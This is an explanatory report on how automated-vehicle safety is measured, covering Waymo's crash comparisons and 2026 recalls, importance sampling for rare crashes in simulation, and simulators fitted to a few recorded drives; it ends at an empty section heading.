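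Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, the US had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it uses the vehicle rate, which is the right one for a fleet that mostly collides with other people's cars. The RAND mileages for crashes used the crash rate. With the vehicle rate, the event-free distance for reported crashes falls from 1.6 million miles to about 0.9 million.

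Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech, raises a more basic objection in the university's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles*. He says companies choose safer environments for their first deployments, and a fair comparison would put the automated car in the same situations that ordinary drivers face. Waymo's weighting by area partly addresses this. But the mileage data are annual averages, so the researchers cannot match the time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five areas has much snow, and the weighting cannot show how the cars would perform on roads they have not driven.

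Critics can also question the comparison with the average driver, since the average includes drunk and drowsy people and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90 per cent fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. This suggests that the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Nobody has measured the effect of impaired drivers, which matters more to a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi than to a city that wants fewer injuries.

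Robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure in a crash. Waymo answers that airbags deploy in empty cars too, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same percentage as injury crashes. This is a good reply, but it does not cover the serious injury figure.

The record also pools many software versions. Waymo says that splitting it would leave too few crashes in each part and that most of the miles are recent anyway. IIHS counted 50 million miles to the end of 2024, which suggests that about four-fifths of the total was driven in the following 18 months, at roughly 12 million miles a month. At that pace, a new version that was only as safe as human drivers would cause about 46 injury crashes a month across the fleet instead of 8. The company would notice that within weeks, but a fault that appears only in a rare situation could go unnoticed for much longer.

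### Failures that appeared in service

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its cars drive tens of billions of miles in simulation, partly to find rare events before the cars encounter them on the road. Even so, several faults were discovered in 2026 while the cars were in service.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away, but nobody was hurt, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it kept its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high, while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo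 suspended its service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026).

The same spring, Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing a lane. The software had either not recognised the construction zone or prioritised avoiding some other hazard. Waymo stopped freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software in June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

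The update did not solve the problem. The documents for a further recall list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Starting 11 November, California barred Waymo from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, but it had no permanent remedy at the end of November.

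Waymo's crash comparison does not cover freeways. Even if it did, the autumn closed-lane incidents would not have appeared in it, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in them. A fleet can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still have a defect serious enough for a recall. The spring cases were also clustered, with 12 of the 13 on two days. Like false activations at a single bridge, such incidents are not independent.

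More simulated miles would not necessarily have exposed these faults. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the recalls, argues that training systems would surely include familiar situations such as floods and roadworks, but that speed, traffic and temporary signs can combine in new ways on the road. It also distinguishes between failing to detect a closure and detecting it but giving priority to another danger. The flooded road looks like the second kind of failure, since the car had detected the water. Simulating floodwater realistically helps only if engineers also test whether the car should have stopped.

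Engineers also need evidence that a repair has worked. In December 2025, Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) because its cars could stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Nearly a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had failed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

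## Hand-built simulation and the search for rare crashes

Engineers can find a fault from crash records only after it has put the public at risk, so they try to produce the crashes in a simulator first. To estimate a crash rate from the simulated crashes, they need good models of the car and its surroundings, and they need to know how often each kind of dangerous encounter happens on the road.

### The parts of a simulator

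A hand-built simulator for testing AEB has to reproduce the car's motion, its sensors, the road and the other road users.

The simplest model of the car's motion is a point that slows at a constant rate. Fuller models calculate how fast the brake pressure builds up, how the weight shifts onto the front wheels and how much grip each tyre has. Small errors in the model can make a collision look like a near miss. Suppose a simulated car stops from 80 km/h just in time to avoid an obstacle, but its brakes respond 0.1 seconds sooner than the real ones. The real car would travel 2.2 metres further before slowing and would hit the obstacle at 21 km/h. If the brake response is right but the real road allows a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared instead of 8, the impact speed is 28 km/h. Carmakers can measure both quantities on a test track, so these errors are comparatively easy to find.

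Outside testers have a harder task because carmakers do not disclose how their cars decide to brake or steer. Huang, Lam and Zhao (2017), in *Sequential Experimentation to Efficiently Test Automated Vehicles*, propose learning a car's responses from track runs. After each run, a statistical model predicts how the car would respond in untested situations and how uncertain each prediction is. The testers then choose the run they expect to change the estimated crash probability most.

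An existing road is fairly easy to model. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues rebuilt a stretch of Interstate 80 in California from surveyors' records and satellite images, and rendered it with a video-game engine. Such records and images give the shape of the lanes, but engineers still have to add puddles, worn markings, roadworks and steel plates.

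Sensors are much harder to simulate. Engineers can skip them by giving the software a list of the objects around the car, with some random error in each position. This is fast, but it tests only the decision to brake and assumes that the camera and radar have found the obstacle. Testing the whole system requires the simulator to produce the camera image or radar echo. O'Kelly and colleagues did this for the camera because complex systems often fail where their components interact. Their camera-based simulations ran about 15 times slower than those without camera images.

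Radar is especially hard to simulate because its waves bounce off guard rails, bridges and other cars, so one object can return several echoes. Hand-built simulators are therefore poorly suited to measuring how often AEB brakes when it shouldn't. If engineers don't think of an object that confuses the radar, they won't put it in the simulator, and the false activation will never appear.

Simple rules for following other vehicles and changing lanes describe most drivers reasonably well in ordinary traffic. Drivers are harder to simulate in the last seconds before a crash, because some brake, some swerve and some do nothing, and recordings contain few examples to learn from. If the simulated drivers react too well, they prevent crashes that would happen on the road.

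Few simulators are built entirely by hand. O'Kelly and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate drivers in videos of highway traffic, then varied 404 network parameters between runs to represent different driving styles. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* combines CARLA, a simulator that renders the surroundings, with a separate highway traffic simulator.

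### From scenarios to a risk per hour

Engineers usually simulate one scenario at a time. A scenario such as a cut-in, where another car moves into the lane just ahead, covers many different encounters. *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis* (Gong, Feng and Pan, 2022) describes each cut-in by the gap when the other car enters the lane and how fast that gap is changing. Recorded driving supplies the probability of each combination of these two values, and the simulator determines which combinations end in a crash. The total probability of those combinations is the failure probability for cut-ins.

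The risk per hour is then a sum over all scenarios:

risk per hour = Σ (scenario's frequency per hour × its failure probability)

Zhao and colleagues replace each scenario's hourly frequency with its share of all encounters, so the same sum gives a risk per encounter. The table applies the hourly version to invented figures for a car with AEB.

| Scenario | Times per hour | Simulated crash probability | Crashes per million hours |
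|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | 2 | 1 in 10 million | 0.2 |
| Another car cuts in | 0.5 | 1 in 1 million | 0.5 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 1.7 |

The rarest scenario contributes more than half of the risk. Its crash probability is the easiest to estimate by simulation, because one run in 1,000 ends in a crash, but its frequency is difficult to measure. Cars that record 10,000 hours of driving will meet about ten such pedestrians, so the estimated frequency has a random error of about 32 per cent. This error alone makes the total risk uncertain by 19 per cent, however many simulations the engineers run. By contrast, a 30 per cent error in the crash probability for hard braking changes the total by less than 4 per cent.

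### Making rare crashes common

Plain simulation draws encounters as often as they occur in traffic and counts the crashes. If the crash probability is p, then N runs produce N × p crashes on average, with a relative random error of about 1/√(N × p). As O'Kelly and colleagues also derive, the number of runs needed for a relative error ε is

N = 1 / (p × ε²)

Estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10 per cent then takes 100 million runs. At one second per run, a single processor would need more than three years. The 10 per cent is one standard error. Being 95 per cent confident that the estimate is within 10 per cent of the true value takes almost four times as many runs.

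Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing dangerous encounters more often and giving each crash a weight. The weight is the encounter's probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulation. Suppose that x measures how hard the car ahead brakes, in standard deviations from the average, that x follows a normal distribution, and that the tested car crashes whenever x exceeds 4.75. The probability of this is about one in a million. The engineers now shift the average of the simulated x from 0 to 4.75, so that half of the runs end in a crash. The weight of a crash at x is

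w(x) = e^(−4.75 × x + 4.75² / 2)

| Braking of the car ahead, x | One simulated crash counts as |
|---|---|
| 4.75 | 1/79,000 of a crash |
| 5.0 | 1/260,000 |
| 5.5 | 1/2.8 million |
| 6.0 | 1/30 million |

The engineers add up the weights of all crashes and divide by the number of runs, including those without a crash. 540 runs will produce about 270 crashes with an average weight of 1/490,000, so the estimate is 270 / 490,000 / 540, or about one in a million.

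The number of runs required depends on how much the weights vary. If runs without a crash have a weight of zero, the formula is

N = (mean squared weight / p² − 1) / ε²

In the example, the mean squared weight is 6.4 times p², so a 10 per cent error requires (6.4 − 1) / 0.1², or about 540 runs. Plain simulation would need about 180,000 times as many.

### How the weights can mislead

The weights are correct only if the engineers know the real distribution of x. If one encounter in a hundred involves a driver whose braking varies twice as much as assumed, the standard deviation over all encounters rises by just 1.5 per cent, but the true crash probability becomes 89 in a million, about 87 times the estimate. The simulation would still give an estimate of one in a million with a 10 per cent error, because that error covers only random variation between runs.

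The engineers would probably not notice the mistake from a modest set of recordings. Of 1,000 recorded encounters, an average of 1.3 would fall beyond three standard deviations under the assumed distribution, and 2.0 under the true one. If the engineers later learn the true distribution, they can recalculate the weights of the same 540 runs and will usually get close to the right answer, but they need many more recorded encounters to learn it.

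The shifted distribution can also miss a class of crashes. Suppose the tested car also crashes when x is below −4.75, perhaps because its software handles sudden acceleration badly. The true crash probability is then two in a million. The simulated x would almost never fall that low, so the estimate would stay at one in a million, with the same small margin of error.

Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, warn that such underestimates are dangerous and extremely hard to detect. They train a neural network on an initial batch of runs to map the dangerous encounters, then look for the most probable point in each dangerous region and sample around these points. Plain sampling needed 43 times as many samples to reach a 10 per cent relative error. The method can still miss a region that the network has not learned. The version they describe also assumes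 a normal distribution, so it does not solve the problem of an unexpected tail.

Longer scenes with more traffic also make the estimate noisier, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all the decisions the engineers have altered. Suppose that altering one decision makes the mean of the squared weights 1.1 times the square of the mean weight. With 100 independent altered decisions, the ratio is 1.1^100, or about 14,000, and a few runs with huge weights dominate the result. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* gives this kind of variance as a reason many methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

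### What the experiments saved

Researchers at the University of Michigan have reported some of the largest savings in test miles. Zhao and Peng (2017) state in *From the Lab to the Street* that their accelerated tests of car-following and cut-ins need 300 to 100,000 times fewer miles than ordinary driving. They modelled the human drivers on recordings that included more than 25 million miles from the Safety Pilot project.

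Part of this saving comes from leaving out uneventful miles. If a cut-in takes a tenth of a mile and happens once every 100 miles, testing only cut-ins cuts the mileage by a factor of 1,000 before any importance sampling. Zhao and Peng checked the accuracy by comparing accelerated simulations with simulations of ordinary driving, but this comparison cannot reveal errors that both share. They list pedestrians, snow, fog and drivers who run red lights among the things still to add.

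O'Kelly and colleagues compared importance sampling with plain simulation of the same scene, in which six cars drive along 2 km of highway. They counted runs in which the time to collision fell below a threshold of between 0.14 and 0.25 seconds. Their method searched for a distribution that made such events more common, and produced 2 to 20 times as many as plain simulation. It did this partly by boxing in the tested car and making the cars behind it 20 per cent faster. They estimated a speedup of 10 to 300 times per processor over driving on a real road, partly because the simulations ran up to 30 times faster than real time.

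The comparison with plain simulation doesn't count the runs used in the search. In the experiment without camera images, the search took 500,000 runs and the final estimate another 100,000. For the rarest event, which had a probability of about one in 100,000, plain simulation with all 600,000 runs would have had about half the standard error of importance sampling. With camera images, the search took 20,000 runs and the estimate 50,000, so importance sampling kept its advantage for the rarest events.

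*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained to decide when a surrounding car should make a dangerous move. The cars otherwise drove as in natural traffic, so most decisions had a weight of one, which kept the product of the weights from varying too widely. Training is difficult because almost nothing in normal traffic is relevant to crashes. The researchers therefore discarded the uncritical moments, which made up 99.3 per cent of the time steps in one experiment.

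In the basic test, a simulated automated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed once per 6.3 million tests in natural traffic and once per 310 or so in the altered traffic, so each crash in the altered traffic counted on average as 1/20,000 of a crash in natural traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million tests in natural traffic and an average of 91,000 in the altered traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar in a simulation of a roundabout in Germany.

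The altered traffic also worked for a different driving model without retraining, reducing the testing needed by a factor of about 1,000. Carmakers could therefore reuse it after a software update. However, when the network learned from the same traffic it was controlling, the test underestimated the crash rate.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates agree on average with plain simulation of natural traffic. If the traffic model is wrong, both methods converge on the same wrong rate. They avoided having to model the car's motion by driving a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks.

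In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, Waymo's Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) combined estimating a failure rate with finding new failures to correct. They started with 44,911 short recordings of real driving and 32 simulated continuations of each, and set the threshold for a near-accident so that 1 per cent of the recordings qualified. They then trained a statistical model to predict which recordings were likely to be dangerous, limiting simulation to the equivalent of 50 full evaluations. Using only five continuations of a recording allowed more evaluations within this limit, but each result was less certain.

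The researchers used the model to pick about 2,200 recordings and found 51 per cent of the near-accidents, compared with 5 per cent for random selection. They report that the variance of the estimated rate was 15 times smaller than with plain sampling and 6 times smaller than with importance sampling based on older difficulty scores.

The figure of 15 probably overstates the gain. The formula for plain simulation gives a relative variance of about 0.044 for 2,200 random recordings, but the paper's plain baseline has 0.135, probably because the baseline picked recordings according to random scores, which gives them unequal weights. Compared with the formula's value, the new method reduces the variance about fivefold.

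Gong and colleagues had earlier mixed detailed simulations of cut-ins with ones that used coarser time steps and so took less computation. This halved the computation required by their method, which already needed fewer runs than its predecessors.

| Work | Event | Reported saving | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Peng | Crashes, injuries and conflicts | 300–100,000 times | Miles of ordinary driving |
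| O'Kelly and colleagues | Very short time to collision | 2–20 times as many events | Plain simulation, without the cost of the search |
| O'Kelly and colleagues | Very short time to collision | 10–300 times per processor | Road driving in real time |
| Arief and colleagues | Dangerous events | 43 times | Plain sampling |
| Feng and colleagues | Crashes | 2,100 times | Plain simulation of natural traffic |
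| Sinha and colleagues | Near-accidents, 1 in 100 | 15 times less variance | A plain baseline with random scores |
| Gong and colleagues | Near-contact after a cut-in | 2 times | Their own method with one simulator |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the possible saving depends on how rare the event is. In the worked example with the normal distribution, importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of about 180,000 for a one-in-a-million event, but only 37 for a one-in-a-hundred event. A fair comparison would use the same event, precision and simulator, and would count the runs spent on training or searching.

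### When to stop testing

In many scenario tests, engineers divide the possible situations into types, run some tests of each and stop when they have covered a chosen share of the types. Even if they cover every type, these tests do not estimate how often the car will crash. Zhao and colleagues object that coverage is not a sound rule for when to stop testing and does not give an estimate of the remaining risk.

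Finding more faults does not necessarily make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults were so rare that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Correcting many such faults may prevent fewer failures than correcting one that causes a failure every five years. Tests that engineers choose for their difficulty can find a disproportionate share of rare faults.

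Zhao and colleagues also show that neither scenario tests nor random driving is always better at finding a fault. Suppose engineers have 100 scenario types and can run 10,000 tests. The car has one fault, which appears in 2 per cent of the encounters of a single type. Running 100 tests of each type gives an 87 per cent chance of finding it. If the engineers instead draw encounters at random from traffic, the chance is only 18 per cent when that type makes up 0.1 per cent of encounters, but finding the fault is almost certain when it makes up 10 per cent. Scenario tests do better when the type makes up less than 1 per cent of encounters, because they give it 1 per cent of the tests.

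Importance sampling answers part of the objection. It estimates a crash rate with a random error, so engineers can stop when the error is small enough, as Feng and colleagues did at 30 per cent, or when the upper limit for the total risk falls below what they will accept. Zhao and colleagues agree that scenario tests can estimate the remaining risk if engineers know how often each scenario occurs and how its details vary. These stopping rules still cover only the scenarios in the simulator, and their accuracy depends on how well the simulator reproduces them.

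Road driving can put an upper limit on the risk from scenarios missing from the list, but the distance needed can again be long. Suppose test cars drive 300,000 miles without meeting an unlisted scenario. Engineers can then be 95 per cent confident that such scenarios occur less than once per 100,000 miles. If each of them ended in a crash, the crash rate could still be 16 times the US rear-end benchmark. Showing that the rate is below the benchmark would take 4.9 million miles, the same as the event-free test of AEB. If only one unlisted scenario in 100 ended in a crash, 49,000 miles would be enough, but engineers cannot check that proportion in simulation because they have not thought of the scenarios.

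### Choosing 118 cases from 56,000

A method from Virginia Tech is designed to estimate a crash rate from a small number of tests. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, started with data from a US study that recorded 33 million miles of ordinary driving. Filtering left 55,920 normal 15-second segments and 90 crashes. They described each segment by 48 numbers, such as the lowest speed and the distance to the nearest vehicle.

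The method first picks 118 cases that differ strongly from one another, so that the set includes unusual situations. The selection included all six of the most extreme segments, those beyond the 99.99th percentile. The method then weights each case so that the weighted set resembles the whole collection. To test an automated car, engineers reconstruct the 118 cases on a track or in a simulator, add up the weights of the cases in which the car crashes, and convert the sum into a crash rate relative to human drivers.

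As a check, the researchers applied the calculation to the human drivers in the recordings, for whom the ratio should be 1. The result was 1.18, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.44 to 3.14. The interval includes 1, but it is so wide that the test could not distinguish a car as safe as human drivers from one that crashes twice as often.

Qian and colleagues have not yet reported results for a real automated car. Their demonstration assumes that a car crashes in five of the 118 test cases. The estimated crash rate is more than 13 times the human rate if those five cases have large weights, and 0.0001 times the human rate if they have tiny weights. The second result is hard to accept because it holds only if each crash represents a small group of very similar situations and the five crashes have no common cause that could also produce crashes elsewhere.

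A perfect score is also hard to interpret, because the formula then gives a crash rate of zero. If the 118 cases were a random sample, passing them all would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the car crashes in fewer than 2.5 per cent of such segments. Human drivers crash in about one segment in 3.5 million, a rate nearly 90,000 times lower. The selection and weights would have to make up for that difference, and the experiments so far do not show that they can.

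The method is more convincing as a common driving test. It would put every company's car through the same mixture of ordinary and unusual situations. Virginia Tech describes a shared library of cases for the industry as a possible next step. However, developers could tune their software to a published library, a weakness of fixed tests that Huang and colleagues also point out. Because the method selects cases partly at random, an assessor could draw a new set for each test and keep it secret until the car arrives.

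## Models fitted to a few recorded drives

A hand-built simulator can be only as accurate as its engineers' knowledge of brakes, tyres, sensors and drivers. When they don't know enough to model a part, they can record some drives and fit that part to the recordings. A small learned simulator of this kind may need only minutes or hours of data, whereas large neural simulators learn from the records of whole fleets.

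### Why a few drives may be enough

A car that logs its speed, steering and brake pressure 100 times a second collects 6,000 samples a minute. Physics also fixes the form of the model, which leaves only a few numbers to find. For example,

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold and a the deceleration. If a car stops in 9.9 m from 40 km/h and in 35.3 m from 80 km/h, the delay must be about 0.2 seconds and the deceleration about 8 metres per second squared. The formula then predicts 20.7 m from 60 km/h. A straight line between the two measured stops would give 22.6 m, and a model without physics would need more stops to discover the curve. But two stops on a dry road contain no information about the deceleration on ice.

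The same reasoning applies to parts that are expensive to measure. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that classical tyre models require extensive measurements on costly machines. It also describes a six-rotor drone model that researchers trained on three minutes of data by building physical constraints into a neural network. *SPLIT* (2026) notes that purely data-driven vehicle models, which lack such constraints, have limited ability to generalise to conditions absent from their training data.

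### Fitting the car's response

Engineers can keep the physical equations and train a network to estimate their coefficients, such as those for tyre forces, as *CAPE* (2026) does. They can also train a network to correct the equations' predictions. *DynSSM* (2026) does both, and its predictions of sideways speed and turning rate were worse without the correction.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Lateral Motion Prediction Model with Improved Response Fidelity*, give a clear example of a learned correction. They recorded 44 lane changes and two slaloms, used 33 of these recordings for training and seven for choosing between versions, and kept six for the final test. Their simulator repeats four steps every hundredth of a second:

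1. A simple physical model predicts the car's sideways acceleration and turning rate from its speed and steering.
2. A neural network looks at the last ten samples and predicts how far the physical model will be off.
3. The simulator adds this correction and calculates the car's new position and direction.
4. The corrected values become the input for the next step.

On test manoeuvres lasting four to five seconds, the typical error in sideways position was 1.24 m with physics alone and 0.48 m with the correction. (These and the other typical errors below are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight.)

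Small errors build up in the fourth step. At 100 km/h, a constant error of a tenth of a degree per second in the turning rate moves the simulated car 2 cm off course after one second and 14 m after 24 seconds. Ye and colleagues trained one version of their network to predict a single step and another to predict 100 steps in a row from its own output. When both received fresh measurements at every step, their errors in sideways speed were almost identical, at about 0.012 metres per second. When they simulated a 24-second recording with measurements only at the start, the typical position error was 2.8 m for the version trained on 100 steps and 77 m for the version trained on one. Physics alone had an error of 25 m, so adding the correction trained on one step made the error about three times as large, even though that correction was very accurate one step ahead.

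This was only one recording, but it shows why engineers should test a simulator over the length of time they intend to simulate. Emergency braking, which is over within a few seconds, is easier to simulate than adaptive cruise control, which runs for hours.

In *Physics-Informed Neural State-Space Modeling of Battery-Electric Vehicle Dynamics*, Pan, Tian and Song (2026) fitted a model of a production electric car to 16 parking manoeuvres, each lasting 21 to 64 seconds. At parking speed, a formula using speed, steering angle and the distance between the axles explains 99.7 per cent of the variation in turning rate, so the network had little left to learn about steering. They repeatedly trained on 12 manoeuvres and tested on the other four. The typical speed error was 0.33 km/h, on manoeuvres that reached only about 3 km/h. The error was still falling as the number of training manoeuvres rose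 from four to 12, so more recordings would probably have reduced it further.

Such a model is limited by the data it was fitted to. Pan and colleagues cap the deceleration command at 0.8 metres per second squared, the limit of the range in their tests. Emergency braking can be ten times as hard, so their model cannot be used to test AEB, even in the same car, though it may be good enough for developing parking software.

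### Starting from a crude simulator

*Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Treven, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) introduces SIMPEL, a method that uses an existing simulator as a Bayesian prior. SIMPEL runs a crude simulator many times with different plausible values for unknown quantities such as mass. To each run it adds a smooth random function, which represents physics that the simulator leaves out. These runs form the prior, which describes what the engineers consider plausible before seeing any data. SIMPEL then fits a set of neural networks to the recordings. Their predictions stay close to the simulator where there are no data and move away from it where the recordings differ from it.

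The researchers tested SIMPEL on a radio-controlled car that had to learn to park in reverse by drifting. Each attempt lasted just over three seconds. With the crude simulator as a prior, the car needed about half as many real attempts to learn as it did with the same kind of network and no simulator. SIMPEL also made better predictions on separate test data from the car when the training set was small. This is good evidence that a rough simulator can reduce the number of real experiments needed during development. But the factor of two applies only to learning to park, not to proving that the car rarely fails at it.

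### Thousands of samples from one drive

Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, had far more samples, 92,077 from several experiments. They built a "digital twin", a model meant to behave like one particular vehicle, for a one-tenth-scale car. They used 60 per cent of the samples to train a network to predict the car's speed from its recent speeds and commands, 20 per cent for a first check and 20 per cent for the final test. On a graph, the predictions lie close to the true speeds, but the paper gives no figure for the error. In a further drive, the network matched the real car's speed better than a simple physical model did, although both reproduced its path well.

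The paper also doesn't state whether the test samples came from separate drives. A car's speed barely changes from one sample to the next, so if neighbouring samples are split between the training and test data, a network can do well on the test by copying its training data. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping whole recordings out of training.

Correlation between neighbouring samples also reduces the amount of information in a drive. If the model's errors in successive samples have a correlation r, then n samples determine the average error about as well as

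n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.99, the 6,000 samples from one minute are worth about 30. For some questions they are worth only one, because the whole minute has the same road surface, tyre temperature and load. Recording at 1,000 samples a second instead of 100 would not help with that, but a second drive on a wet day would.

### Fitting a driver

To test how AEB affects the traffic behind it, a simulator also needs human drivers. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, which calculates how a driver accelerates behind another car:

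acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

s* = s₀ + v × T + v × Δv / (2 × √(a × b))

Here v is the driver's speed, s the gap to the car ahead, s* the desired gap and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. Five numbers describe the driver: the desired speed v₀, the standstill gap s₀, the preferred time gap T, the maximum acceleration a and the comfortable braking b.

A recording rarely determines all five parameters. Suppose a driver follows another car at a steady 25 metres per second, and the recording implies a desired gap of 42 m. The driver might want 2 m at a standstill plus 1.6 seconds of travel, or 12 m plus 1.2 seconds, and both fit the recording perfectly. But in a traffic jam at 5 metres per second, the first combination gives a desired gap of 10 m and the second gives 18 m. The steady drive also contains no information about comfortable braking, because the gap never closes.

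Bayesian calibration keeps all the plausible combinations of the five numbers. Engineers start with a prior over the combinations, simulate a driver with each one behind the recorded car ahead, and give more probability to those that reproduce the recorded driver's movements. They then simulate new situations with many combinations drawn from the updated distribution, called the posterior. If these combinations produce different driving in a traffic jam, the simulated results show that range.

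Doing this separately for thousands of drivers takes a lot of computing. Kong, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration*, therefore trained a network on simulated drivers whose five numbers they knew. Given a 15-second recording of a real driver, the network produces the posterior directly. They tested the method on drivers held out from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Over 10 seconds, the typical error in the gap was 2.46 m, compared with 3.38 m for the better of two older Bayesian models. Much of this improvement may come from fitting each driver individually, because the older models used one posterior for everyone. Recordings much longer than 15 seconds added little.

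The test was fairly easy. The simulation restarted from the true position for every 10-second window, so errors had little time to build up, and the car ahead always moved as it had in the recording. Even so, some windows had much larger errors than others. Kong and colleagues link these errors to situations such as abrupt stop-and-go traffic, which are closer than steady cruising to what an AEB test needs.

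The calibration also has to allow for driving that the formula doesn't predict. If a driver's acceleration typically differs from the formula by 0.3 metres per second squared, and the difference changes at random five times a second, most of it cancels out and the gap is off by about 2.4 m after 10 seconds. If the driver is inattentive and the difference lasts the whole time, the gap is off by 15 m. Kong and colleagues tried both independent differences and differences correlated over time. The correlated version reduced the typical gap error from 2.63 to 2.46 m and gave a more realistic spread of outcomes.

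### Fitting a sensor's errors

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, fitted a model to the errors of a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. They used recordings of a one-tenth-scale car driving around an indoor track. Shiny surfaces deflected some of the beams, so the walls appeared to have gaps. Earlier researchers had trained 12 steering programs for this car and proved mathematically that they were all safe in a simulator without these lidar errors, but each program crashed the real car at least once.

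Waite and colleagues had 115 recorded runs, about ten for each program. They built their noise model as follows:

1. They estimated where the car was at the moment of each scan.
2. They calculated the distances that a perfect lidar would have measured from there.
3. They marked the beams for which the recorded distance was very different.
4. They trained a network to predict, from the car's position and the perfect scan, which beams would go wrong.
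5. In the simulator, they replaced the distance for each of those beams with the lidar's maximum range.

The researchers trained five such networks of different sizes and compared the simulated runs with the real ones. The numbers in their results table must be percentages of safe runs, as the table's heading indicates, although the caption and the text refer to crashes. If they were crash percentages, the programs with a 0 would never have crashed on the real car, but according to the appendix every program did.

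| Steering program | Safe runs, real car | Safe runs, simulator with five noise models |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 8–25% |
| B | 20% | 20–43% |
| C | 0% | 27–32% |
| D | 40% | 84–89% |
| The other eight | 80–90% | 62–100% |

None of Program C's ten runs on the real car was safe, but about 29 per cent of its simulated runs were. If its true rate were 29 per cent, all ten real runs would still be unsafe about 3 per cent of the time. With 12 programs to compare, one such mismatch could be due to chance. Program D's mismatch is less likely to be. If 88 per cent of its runs were really safe, the probability of four or fewer safe runs in ten would be about 4 in 10,000.

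Both errors make the car look safer than it is. The researchers had too few runs to keep any for a separate test, so the networks had already trained on these recordings, yet the errors still appeared. One possible cause is that the simulated car moves without tyre slip, which a better lidar model would not correct. Waite and colleagues describe the simulated and real crash counts as very close, which is fair for most of the programs but not for D.

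The simulator was more useful for ranking the programs. With all five noise models, A, B and C came out as the three worst, as they were in reality. An engineer could have used it to reject those three without damaging a car, but would have kept D, which crashed in six runs out of ten.

### When new software changes the drive

Recordings show how a car and its surroundings behaved under the old software. New AEB software that brakes earlier and harder leads to speeds, gaps and positions that the recordings may not contain. It may also change how people behind the car drive. A driver model fitted to calm motorway traffic gives little basis for predicting how they would react to an emergency stop.

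Small errors can also matter more once the parts of a simulator interact. Pan and colleagues compared 15 models of the car's motor, brakes and steering. They measured how closely each model matched its own recorded signal and how accurately the whole simulated car moved with that model in place. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.07. The motor model that matched its signal best made the simulated car unstable. Retraining the brake model to match the car's speed instead of the brake pressure reduced the complete simulator's typical speed error from 0.26 to 0.23 km/h.

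Software tuned inside a learned simulator also tends to exploit the simulator's mistakes, as Treven and colleagues warn. If the simulated brakes respond 0.1 seconds too soon, an automatic search for the latest safe moment to brake will choose a moment 0.1 seconds too late for the real car. The simulator will show no collisions, because the chosen moment is safe with the simulated brakes. Engineers can find this error only by driving the real car with the new software.

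### Ten braking runs

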